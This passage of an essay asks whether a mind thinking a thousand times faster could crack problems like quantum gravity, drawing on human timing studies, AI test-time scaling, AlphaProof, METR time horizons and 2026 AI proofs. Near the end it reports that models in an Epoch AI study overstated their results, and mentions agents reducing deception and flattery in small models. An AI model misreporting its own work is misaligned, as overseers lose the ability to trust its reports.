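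People who took longer were less often right in reading but more often right in problem solving. The association in problem solving was stronger on harder problems and weaker among more skilled people. Goldhammer and colleagues explain the difference between reading and problem solving by how much of a task has become automatic. A fluent reader takes in a simple text without effort, so slowness is a sign that the reader is struggling. Nobody can solve an unfamiliar problem that way, and working through it carefully takes time. They cite an earlier study by Neubauer in which slower people did worse on easy pattern puzzles, no differently on medium ones, and better on hard ones.

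People who spent longer on the hardest problems in this study were more likely to solve them, which is encouraging for a mind that could think for centuries. But people chose their own pace, and some who answered a hard question quickly had probably given up, so part of the association may reflect persistence. About 12% of people solved even the hardest problem, so the study doesn't show whether more time would help with a problem nobody has solved, such as quantum gravity.

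Measuring what people gain from more time requires giving them different amounts of time for the same questions. Brent Bridgeman and colleagues did this in *Impact of Fewer Questions per Section on SAT I Scores* (2004), using a section of the American college entrance test that did not count towards students' results. Some students had 30 minutes for 35 verbal questions, and others had 30 minutes for only 23 of them, which gave them about 78 seconds a question instead of 51. Bridgeman and colleagues then compared the two groups' scores on the 23 shared questions.

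The extra time raised verbal scores by less than 10 points on a scale from 200 to 800, and a similar change to the mathematics section raised scores by less than 30. High-scoring students tended to gain more, as stronger chess players do from a slower clock, and students who scored 400 or less gained nothing. There seems to be a limit to how much time can help a weak reasoner, although 50% more time is a small increase. Those students might also have needed to learn more algebra more than they needed extra time.

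### From hours to centuries

No one in these experiments had more than a few hours to think. A standard chess game gives players about thirty times as long as a blitz game, or about five doublings. A thousand years of continuous thought is about 3.5 million times as long as the two and a half hours of a standard game, or nearly 22 more doublings. Players of correspondence chess have days for each move, but many now consult engines, so their games now provide little evidence about what people gain from the extra time.

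A thousand years would also give a person time to become more skilled, as a chess player can become a master with ten more years and not just look further ahead, as they could with an extra hour. Regan's experience during the pandemic suggests that this improvement comes more from the amount of practice than from long thought about each move. Young players who studied and played online, mostly at fast speeds, improved as quickly as he would have expected from slow tournaments. We have to look at careers to estimate what a scientist could gain from centuries of learning.

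The economist Benjamin Jones (2009) argued in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* that each generation of researchers has more to learn before it can add anything. They can respond by studying longer or specializing more narrowly, and narrow specialists have to work in teams. American patent records fit this account. Inventors' age at their first patent rose by about 0.6 years a decade, their teams grew by about 17% a decade, and they became less likely to switch fields.

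In *Age and Great Invention* (2010), Jones estimated how this affected Nobel laureates and famous inventors. They typically became active in research at about 23 at the start of the twentieth century and at about 31 by its end. They did not make up for the later start by producing more in later life.

Jones's evidence is the best from human careers in favour of the sped-up scientist. Eight more years of training take up a fifth of a forty-year career, but less than 1% of a thousand years. At 1,000 times normal speed, the scientist would finish them in about three days. Even if it took ten years to reach the frontier of a field, the scientist could reach it in ten fields within a century and have nine centuries left. One person would then know what is now divided among ten specialists who may never meet. The burden Jones describes is a shortage of time, and a faster mind has plenty of time.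 His evidence does not show that the same person can excel in ten fields, since the people he studied rarely had the chance to try.

### Age and great discoveries

Scientists usually don't do their best work shortly before they retire, as they would if experience kept adding to ability. In *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity* (2011), Jones and Bruce Weinberg examined 525 Nobel prizes in physics, chemistry and medicine from 1901 to 2008. In the early years, about two-thirds of the winners had done their prizewinning work before the age of 40 and about a fifth before 30. By 2000, almost none had done it before 30, and the typical age was in the late forties.

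The rise in age fits the burden of knowledge, but it was not steady in physics. Physics laureates became younger while quantum mechanics was being developed. The share of work by people aged 30 or under peaked at 31% in 1923, and Werner Heisenberg was 23 when he wrote the theory's founding paper in 1925. Jones and Weinberg link youthful discovery to theoretical work and to periods when newcomers need less of the old knowledge. If quantum gravity needs a comparable break with the past, a scientist's first decade may be more valuable than the ninetieth, which makes Hanson's suggestion of starting again from a saved younger copy more attractive.

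Scientists may make fewer great discoveries late in their careers for reasons that would not affect a sped-up scientist, such as running laboratories, sitting on committees and falling ill. *Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact* (Sinatra et al., 2016) supports a milder view of ageing. In the sequence of papers each scientist published, the most cited one was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. Scientists' most cited papers tend to come early mainly because they publish more when they are young.

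That removes one reason to expect decline, but it isn't evidence of growth. In Sinatra's model, each scientist has a personal factor that multiplies the impact of every paper and stays about the same throughout a career. Each paper is therefore like a lottery ticket with the same odds, and a thousand years of work would give the scientist 25 careers' worth of tickets. However, citations are a crude measure of discovery, and work that takes thirty years of preparation may be too rare to show up in them.

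Suppose 1,000 physicists have each spent a career on quantum gravity and all of them have failed. If their chances were equal and independent, each probably had less than a 0.3% chance of success, because with better odds at least one would very likely have succeeded. A scientist who worked for a thousand years would have the equivalent of twenty-five forty-year careers, which at those odds gives at most about a 7% chance. An exceptional scientist would start with better odds than the average physicist, and mastering ten fields might improve them further. But success would be likely only if the later centuries were far more productive than the first, and ordinary careers show no such acceleration over their forty years.

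## What AI models gain from more time to think

Researchers can freeze an AI model so that its abilities stay fixed, then let it make one attempt at a problem or a thousand, or reason for a paragraph or for fifty pages. They can't rerun a physicist's career in the same way. The results show what extra thinking adds to an otherwise unchanged mind.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose that each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, whatever happens in the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

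1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Chance per attempt | Chance after 1,000 attempts | Chance after 1,000,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 63% | Almost 100% |
| One in a million | 0.1% | 63% |
| Zero | Zero | Zero |

The 7% estimate for a physicist with twenty-five careers comes from this formula, with k = 25 and p just under 0.003.

Much of the dispute about the sped-up scientist is over p, the chance that an ordinary attempt succeeds. If p is small but not negligible, a thousandfold speed-up can turn it into a good chance of success. The dog argument implies that p is zero, in which case speed changes nothing. If p is one in a million, speed helps in principle, but the sceptic is right in practice because a thousand attempts will almost certainly fail. Past failures are a poor guide to which case applies. A thousand failures in a row are certain if p is zero, 99.9% likely if it is one in a million,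 and still 37% likely if it is 0.001.

The formula is too optimistic when attempts fail for the same reason. Suppose the scientist's approach has a 1% chance of suiting the problem, in which case each attempt succeeds one time in ten. Otherwise, every attempt fails. The average chance per attempt is still 0.001, but the chance that at least one of a thousand attempts succeeds is now only 1%.

AI models do tend to fail in this way. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements by a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports that an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally makes six runs per task. If every run had an independent 50% chance of success, six runs would produce at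 least one success on 98% of the tasks, rather than about two-thirds. But an agent with a 10% chance of success would fail all six runs more than half the time, so some of the tasks that look impossible may just need more attempts.

The formula is too pessimistic when the solver learns from its failures. Suppose p starts at one in a million and doubles after every hundred attempts. The chance of at least one success in a thousand attempts is then about 10%, roughly a hundred times what it would be without learning. Doubling zero still gives zero, so a solver that starts with no chance must first learn something that makes success possible, such as a new concept.

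### Scores rise with computation

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had models attempt the same problems many times. One set of problems was real bugs in open-source software, where a computer can check each fix by running tests. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt at each. With 250 attempts at each, it found a working fix for 56%, more than the 43% that the best system at the time fixed with one attempt.

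Some faults must have been far harder for this model than others, since 44% were still unfixed after 250 attempts. If every fault had had the same 15.9% chance of being fixed on each attempt, ten attempts would have fixed 82% of them and 250 would have fixed practically all. On average, each doubling of the number of attempts added about five percentage points to the share fixed. Brown and colleagues often found similarly steady gains on other tasks, over a ten-thousandfold range in the number of attempts.

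A correct answer among 250 is useful only if somebody can pick it out. Tests do that for software, but most questions have no such check. OpenAI trained o1, released in September 2024, to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. With no test to check its answers, o1 scored 74% on the AIME, a qualifying exam for the American mathematical olympiad, with one attempt per question, while the older GPT-4o scored 12%. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, and using another program to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. The jump from 12% to 74% reflects better training as well as longer reasoning, but the later gains came from more attempts by the same model.

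*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports that the scores of o1 and DeepSeek's R1 rose roughly with the logarithm of the computation they used. Each doubling of computation added about the same amount to the score, as it does with chess programs, so a thousandfold increase would add only about ten times as much as a single doubling.

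Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that AI progress sped up on several measures around the time reasoning models arrived in 2024. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

Longer reasoning can also do harm. Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer. In one, the model has to count a few objects, but the question also includes an irrelevant probability or piece of computer code. For example, it might mention an apple and an orange, add a 61% chance that the apple is a Red Delicious, and ask how many fruits there are. When they reasoned for longer, some models tried to use the extra number and abandoned the correct answer, two.

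In chess, the moves that take longest are often bad because players think longest about hard positions. Difficulty doesn't fully explain these results, since in part of the study the researchers set how much the models should reason. But they had designed the tasks to expose this weakness, and the same models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic tests however long they reasoned. The study shows that extra thinking can be harmful, without showing that it usually is.

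Training can turn the harm from longer reasoning into a benefit. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) studied models that answer questions about sound. An untrained model's accuracy collapsed when it reasoned for longer, and a model rewarded only for correct answers had erratic results. When the researchers also rewarded good reasoning, accuracy rose with reasoning length to a peak of 76.5%. A version that they penalized for overthinking reached 77.1% with only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning, about two sentences.

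Using time well therefore seems to be a skill, and speeding up a mind would not by itself provide it. A trained scientist has more of this skill than an untrained audio model, but has practised it over decades rather than centuries.

### Does practice add ability or only make it easier to reach?

Most of the recent gains in reasoning came from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) tested whether this gives a model new abilities. It compared the share of problems that models solved at least once in k attempts, before and after the training.

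The trained models did better with one attempt, but the untrained ones solved more problems with many attempts. To see how this can happen, suppose there are ten problems, and the untrained model has a 1% chance of solving each one per attempt. Training raises that chance to 50% on seven of them and lowers it to zero on the other three. With one attempt, the trained model solves 35% of the problems on average and the untrained one 1%. But the trained model can never solve more than 70%, and the untrained one overtakes it after about 120 attempts.

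Yue and colleagues also found that models trained with reinforcement learning used chains of reasoning that they could already produce before that training. They concluded that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing ability easier to reach. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's worked answers, did add new patterns of reasoning. If people were the same, a scientist who practised alone would become quicker and more reliable at familiar kinds of thinking, but would need a teacher to learn new ones.

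A model can be right by luck, which weakens this evidence. Every answer on the AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses have a 63% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues also tested models on programming problems, where luck is a less plausible explanation because a solution has to pass tests.

Critics can also object to how the models were trained. Reinforcement learning needs successes to learn from, so a model learns nothing from problems it never solves. A curriculum therefore starts with problems the model sometimes solves, which can bring slightly harder ones within reach. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that this training can take a model beyond its original ability.

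Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, described by Hubert and colleagues, supports the critics. It writes proofs in Lean, a proof-checking program. A neural network suggests the next step of a proof and estimates how many steps remain, while a search program explores the most promising lines. AlphaProof learned mainly by trying to prove or disprove about 80 million statements, which a language model had translated into Lean from about a million ordinary problems. By the end of training, it could solve about 30% of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems with only 300 rounds of search. Versions from earlier in training could not do that even with vastly more search.

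This is direct evidence that practice can do what extra search can't, at least within the amounts of search the researchers tried. AlphaProof did most of this practice without a teacher, but it could use Lean to check reliably whether each attempt had worked.

### How AlphaProof learns from one problem

As the models discussed so far think, they add to what they have written down, but their networks stay the same. A scientist's brain changes over years of work on a problem, and people who expect the scientist to succeed are counting on this kind of learning. AlphaProof provides a test of it, because it can keep training after it meets a problem it can't solve.

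The system first uses a language model to write easier or related variants of the target problem, such as special cases, generalizations, analogies and intermediate results that might help. The researchers guided the model with 791 examples, each pairing a problem with a variant. The system then uses promising variants to generate more, in up to 15 rounds, and ends up with hundreds of thousands for a single target.

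AlphaProof next tries to prove or disprove the variants, along with the target itself. Lean checks every attempt, and the network learns from the successful ones. The system prioritizes statements it solves only some of the time, which keeps most of the practice near the edge of its ability. As the network improves, statements that were too hard become useful practice. Training on that problem stops when the system proves the target.

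Hubert and colleagues measured the results on past Olympiad problems, excluding geometry, and on problems from the Putnam, an American contest for undergraduates. A TPU-hour is one hour of running a single TPU, one of Google's AI chips.

| Computation per problem | Method | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | Search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | Search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
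| 50 TPU-days | Learning from variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days | Learning from variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The last row represents 1,000 times as much computation as 12 TPU-hours, the same factor as in the thought experiment. The extra computation raised the share of Olympiad problems solved by 14.6 percentage points, which Hubert and colleagues present as a gain beyond what search alone achieves.

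But part of the gain may come from using more computation. Between two minutes and 12 hours, each doubling of search raised the share of Olympiad problems solved by about 1.2 percentage points. If search had continued to improve at that rate, 500 TPU-days would have solved about 56%, two points less than learning did. On the Putnam problems, the same calculation gives 53%, three points less. Search may well level off before that point, as it did for the earlier versions of AlphaProof, in which case learning would account for more of the gain. A fair comparison would give both methods the same amount of computation.

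The gains were also uneven. After learning from variants, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the Olympiad's number theory problems and 72.6% of its algebra problems, but only 20.3% of those in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. At the 2024 Olympiad, it solved three problems, including one that only five contestants solved, but neither of the two combinatorics problems. It trained for two to three days on each problem it solved. Contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours for the whole exam (Google DeepMind, 2024).

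A year later, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad within the contestants' time limit. They did not use Lean or train for days on each problem, because better general ability had made most of that extra time unnecessary.

Competition problems also lack the difficulty that matters most for quantum gravity. Hubert and colleagues note that these problems use a fixed library of known concepts, while research mathematicians must keep adding new ones. They describe the move from solving problems to building theories as particularly hard. A variant of an Olympiad problem still uses familiar concepts, so AlphaProof shows that a system can learn new ways to use existing concepts, but not that it can invent new ones, as Fermat would have had to do with modular forms to prove his last theorem.

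### Learning with partial credit

Newer systems also train on the problem they are trying to solve. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul et al., 2026) describes one called TTT-Discover, which uses no variants of the problem. The model proposes complete solutions, a program scores them, and training reinforces whatever produced the better ones. The model doesn't have to get better at anything else, and its average attempt can be poor as long as one is outstanding.

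TTT-Discover needs problems with partial credit, such as making a program run faster, where every small improvement raises the score. If an answer can only be marked right or wrong, a model that has never been right has nothing to learn from. Yuksekgonul and colleagues name these right-or-wrong problems, and problems that no program can score, as the most important direction for future work. AlphaProof's variants are one way to handle right-or-wrong problems, because a model can succeed on an easier statement before it succeeds on the target.

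*Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) trains only a small model, which suggests high-level changes, while a larger model that stays the same writes out the full solutions. In one task, each solution is a complete computer program that packs irregular shapes made of squares. The small model learns which kinds of change tend to improve the score, a narrow version of what researchers call judgment about where to look next.

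A physicist working on quantum gravity could also get partial credit, for example by recovering Einstein's theory of gravity as a special case, but a false theory could earn the same credit.

### People and agents with the same hours

In November 2024, METR published RE-Bench, which gave people and AI agents the same seven problems in AI research engineering and the same number of hours. More than sixty experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR designed the problems so that most experts could make progress in that time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that the experts could use AI tools.

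With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. The experts were slightly ahead with eight hours and scored twice as high as the agents with 32. The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person, but the experts made better use of their time.

That result supports the view that speed does not add ability, but the 32-hour scores are the best of several shorter attempts. Nobody worked on a problem for 32 hours without starting again, and the human advantage at that length partly reflects differences between experts.

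The evidence that AI agents fall behind people on long problems is also out of date. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same coding and optimization tasks. An agent from 2024 would presumably still fall behind on long problems today, so the improvement is mainly evidence about new models and provides little evidence about what more time does for an old one.

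### How long a task can a model complete?

The update also extends METR's best-known measurement, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, estimated a horizon of about 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kinniment and colleagues now find a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

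METR describes the horizon as a measure of difficulty, so a 27-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for 27 hours. When agents succeed, METR says, they usually finish several times faster than people. The trend compares different models, so it can't show what one model gains from more time.

METR's measure of task length does show whether models can complete long chains of work, which the scientist would have to do for centuries. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. In a typical long task, someone repairs a complex system, and each repair exposes a new fault that they can understand only if they remember what they have already tried. A model that can handle a day of such work is less likely to lose track of what it is doing than one that can handle an hour.

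A thousand years of continuous thought is about 8.8 million hours, or 18 more doublings from 27 hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that would take about five and a half years, but nobody could check the result against a person. Even tasks that take a working day are hard to check. As of January, METR (2026) had measured how long people took on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. These comparisons assume that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) examined 228 tasks and found that human time is a good guide to their difficulty for AI overall, though the relationship bends for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes.

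Agents have much shorter time horizons on ordinary research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on the company's own research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. These figures suggest a 50% horizon of around two hours, less than a tenth of METR's highest figure.

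Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's tasks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam concludes that METR's benchmark badly overstates what AI can do in practice. But part of the gap arises because METR measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people who are new to the project. Someone who knows the project well may need much less time, as little as a tenth by Naam's account. A tenfold difference would still leave a gap of three or four times, which probably reflects how messy real work is. METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the work as a whole.

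The November update included some tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. For now, more attempts by a model would mostly give the staff more designs to read. These failures may not last, since Kinniment and colleagues report that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

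## Open problems as a test of AI

In July 2025, soon after language models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the mathematician Daniel Litt wrote that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was not clearly on the horizon. Sixteen months later, a mathematician working with Claude had a proof. AI systems settled hundreds of other open problems that autumn, so the thought experiment can now be compared with some real cases.

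Nearly all the open problems used to test AI come from mathematics and theoretical computer science, where researchers don't have to wait for experiments such as growing cells. Kelly's objection therefore hardly applies. These cases are relevant to the other doubt, that a mind may never find the idea it needs, however long it thinks.

### A new code for the Unique Games Conjecture

A unique game is a puzzle in which every point on a diagram gets one of a fixed number of colours. Each rule links two points, so that the colour of one determines the colour of the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, it is easy to find by picking a colour for one point, following the rules from there, and trying another colour if the rules conflict.

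The puzzle gets much harder when no colouring is perfect. In some puzzles, a colouring can obey 99% of the rules, while in others no colouring obeys more than 1%. In 2002 Subhash Khot, then a doctoral student, conjectured that with enough colours, telling these two kinds apart is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that people cared because the conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating a standard method of approximation is NP-hard.

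To prove such a statement, researchers take a problem they know to be hard and rewrite it as a unique game. They usually encode each colour as a long string of bits, and choose the code so that a test of only a few bits exposes most cheating. For 24 years nobody found a code and a test that worked under the strict rules of a unique game.

An unreleased OpenAI model found a proof, and the company published it on 6 October 2026. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She told him that the model's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", and that this code was built recursively and was neither of the field's familiar codes. She also found the paper so badly written that she needed another AI model to piece together its main claims. Lean has checked the proof, so the bad writing is no reason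 to doubt the theorem.

Mathematicians were getting close without AI. Dor Minzer of MIT first heard rumours of the AI proof on 11 September, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026). Three days later he and two doctoral students posted 95 pages proving a weaker version, in which a rule may leave up to four acceptable colours for a point. Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) reports that Minzer had spent seven years on related problems and that the students' proof also relied on a new code. The conjecture seems closer to where Fermat's Last Theorem stood in 1986 than to where it stood in 1637. At 1,000 times human speed, Minzer's seven years would have taken two and a half days, and a few more subjective decades might well have brought him to the full result.

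The model apparently needed little time. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result in the release took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The company gave no separate figure for this proof. It also said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who would treat that description as unverified until outsiders can use the model and repeat the results.

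### The cheapest network

Suppose a company wants to connect a set of towns and knows the price of every possible cable. It can find the cheapest network by sorting the cables from cheapest to most expensive, then adding each one that joins two groups of towns not yet connected to each other. Computer scientists call the result a minimum spanning tree. The time needed to sort a list grows somewhat faster than the list's length, and researchers wanted a method whose running time grew only in proportion to the number of cables.

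In the 1990s they found one that relied on random choices. In 2000 Bernard Chazelle came close without randomness, missing by a factor that stays below about five for any network anyone could build. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song removed that factor in a paper they posted on 23 November 2026. In a post that month, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and that they had verified, simplified and clarified the work.

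In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published a method that they could prove was as fast as any possible method, up to a constant factor, although nobody knew how fast that was. If the new algorithm works only by comparing prices, as the standard version of the problem requires, the 2002 method had matched its speed all along, up to a constant factor. In that case, people had a fast enough method for 24 years and lacked only a proof of its speed. Finding that proof required no new measurements, so a faster thinker might fill this sort of gap.

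### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function starts from the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which mathematicians extend to complex values of s. The points where the function equals zero determine how irregularly the primes are spread. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann guessed that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every zero lies on the line where the real part of s is one half.

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* described an earlier attempt, in which a staff member asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it used earlier human research to raise the share of zeros proven to be on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. In October, OpenAI's model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker claim that the zeros stay at least a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they might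 lie.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a full proof on 20 November. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* outlines where it came from. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found a new proof of a similar statement in a simpler number system. His method builds a polynomial with a repeated root at each solution of an equation. A polynomial cannot have more roots than its degree, so this limits the number of solutions. But the method uses derivatives to show that the roots are repeated, and whole numbers have nothing that does the same job.

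Alpöge found that a long chain of mathematical transformations could substitute for the derivative, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the two worked for about six weeks, and that Alpöge chose the directions while Claude took on more of the argument as they went. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end, and he admits he has not yet mastered the parts it supplied.

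The proof has about 17 million lines of Lean, and independent groups confirmed it within a day. Much of that length was unnecessary. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that a team cut it to about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original.

A scientist thinking 1,000 times faster would get through six weeks in an hour, but the six weeks came after 167 years of work by other people. A sped-up Alpöge without Claude might also have stalled at the steps he had not mastered. The problem may not have needed AI, however. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Masullo wrote without AI and had shared with colleagues months earlier. Datta notes that the draft still has gaps. If Masullo can close them, a person thinking at ordinary speed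 had nearly solved the problem too.

Experts had badly misjudged how long a proof would take. Only a month before, Terence Tao of UCLA had suggested 2050 as a possible date for an AI-assisted proof. That should make us wary of confident predictions about how long quantum gravity will take to solve.

### Did the models supply the missing theory?

In March 2026, Tao said mathematicians were fairly sure that the Riemann hypothesis would require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that nobody had linked. The scientist in the thought experiment might find a new connection by patiently searching the existing literature, but would have to develop a new type of mathematics.

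The clearest case of AI connecting distant fields came in May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. In 1946, Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He believed that a slightly skewed square grid was close to the best arrangement. The model found better arrangements using number systems from algebraic number theory, which geometers had thought remote from the question.

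According to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*, Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website of Erdős's problems, said that to find the same answer a person would have had to spend serious time on the problem, bet that Erdős was wrong, want to move the construction into other number systems, and know a specialized branch of number theory. Bloom thought the AI combined "superhuman levels of patience" with very wide technical knowledge. A sped-up scientist could have acquired both, since the specialized theory was decades old and in any good library. It is harder to say whether the scientist would have thought to bet against Erdős.

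It is less clear how much of the later proofs is new. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says that the quasi-Riemann proof used many ideas people had toyed with but never put together. At first glance, he thought the proof of the full Riemann hypothesis had "completely different ingredients". His colleague James Maynard said it was too early to tell how much of it was new theory rather than existing technique. Kevin Buzzard, who helped verify it, said that mathematicians knew the proof was correct but did not know what it was.

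Moshkovitz's remark is the best evidence so far that a model can invent the tools it needs, since the new code was not in the existing literature. Still, the code is one construction made for one purpose, in a field where researchers had been inventing codes for thirty years. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needed both the Frey curve and Galois theory, and the new code is more like the Frey curve.

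### The problems that did not fall

OpenAI's October release contained 372 groups of related results. They came from about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, so the model produced roughly one group for every eleven problems. Huxiu reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a wrong sign and corrected fourteen others.

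Adamczewski and Bloom ran a more controlled test in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom chose 68 open conjectures in advance for their difficulty and interest. Five AI models each got one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with no human help and a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two, and the other four models settled none.

GPT-6 Astra solved one of Erdős's oldest problems when Adamczewski and Bloom allowed more spending. The problem concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same total. The powers of two 1, 2, 4, 8 form such a set, and so do 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest member is slightly smaller. Erdős guessed in 1931 that the largest member could be smaller than the largest of equally many powers of two by at most a constant factor. GPT-6 Astra proved him wrong, using a sequence of specially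 chosen matrices to show that the factor can be arbitrarily large.

These are its results over all the attempts, some of which had larger budgets:

| Erdős problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Working time for each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sets with distinct totals) | Disproved | 2 of 4 | 27 and 84 hours |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | 5 to 19 hours |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | 8 to 17 hours |
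| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | 20 hours |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | 41 hours |
| 56 other conjectures | Unsolved | 0 of 172 | None |

Extra attempts settled more conjectures, but at a higher average cost. The first run settled two for about $20,000, while all the attempts together settled five for more than $220,000.

The 172 failures rule out little. They are consistent with no chance of success, but also with a 1.7% chance on every attempt, which would still produce 172 failures in a row about one time in twenty. If the chance were 1.7%, a thousand attempts at any one of the conjectures would almost certainly include a success, for about $300,000 at the original budget.

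### Research without a proof checker

AI did much worse on some research outside mathematics. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, from October 2026, asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Their reports overstated these results. Two newer models, which already knew of the human method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

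Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions whose human answers were still unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

Baig, Joren and Benton tested judgment more directly in *TASTE* (2026). A model reads two proposals for AI safety research and predicts which one experts preferred. On 92 such pairs, the best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, and the researchers estimated that people would agree 77% of the time. Random guessing would do at least as well as that model about 4% of the time, so its score is weak evidence of any skill. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

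AI agents have done better when someone had already found a way to measure the problem. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents at Anthropic work on ten faults in small open models, including deception and a tendency to flatter the user. The agents could measure each fault, and they reduced all ten. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

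### Checking, experiments or judgment

A reliable check lets a model discard its bad attempts and learn from its successes, as AlphaProof did. This is consistent with the results for both the proofs and the alignment agents. But Epoch AI's task also had a score, and the models did poorly on it. The 63 remaining Erdős conjectures are unresolved even though they have the most reliable checker available. A good check makes success more likely, but it doesn't supply the idea needed to solve the problem.

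Slow experiments don't fully explain why AI does badly on some research problems. The alignment agents succeeded even though they, like the agents in Epoch AI's study, had to train and test models. On TASTE, which involves no experiments, the models did hardly better than chance. Experiments probably made Epoch AI's task harder, because each idea cost money to try. But none of these studies involved anything as slow as a drug trial, so they provide little evidence about Kelly's main examples.

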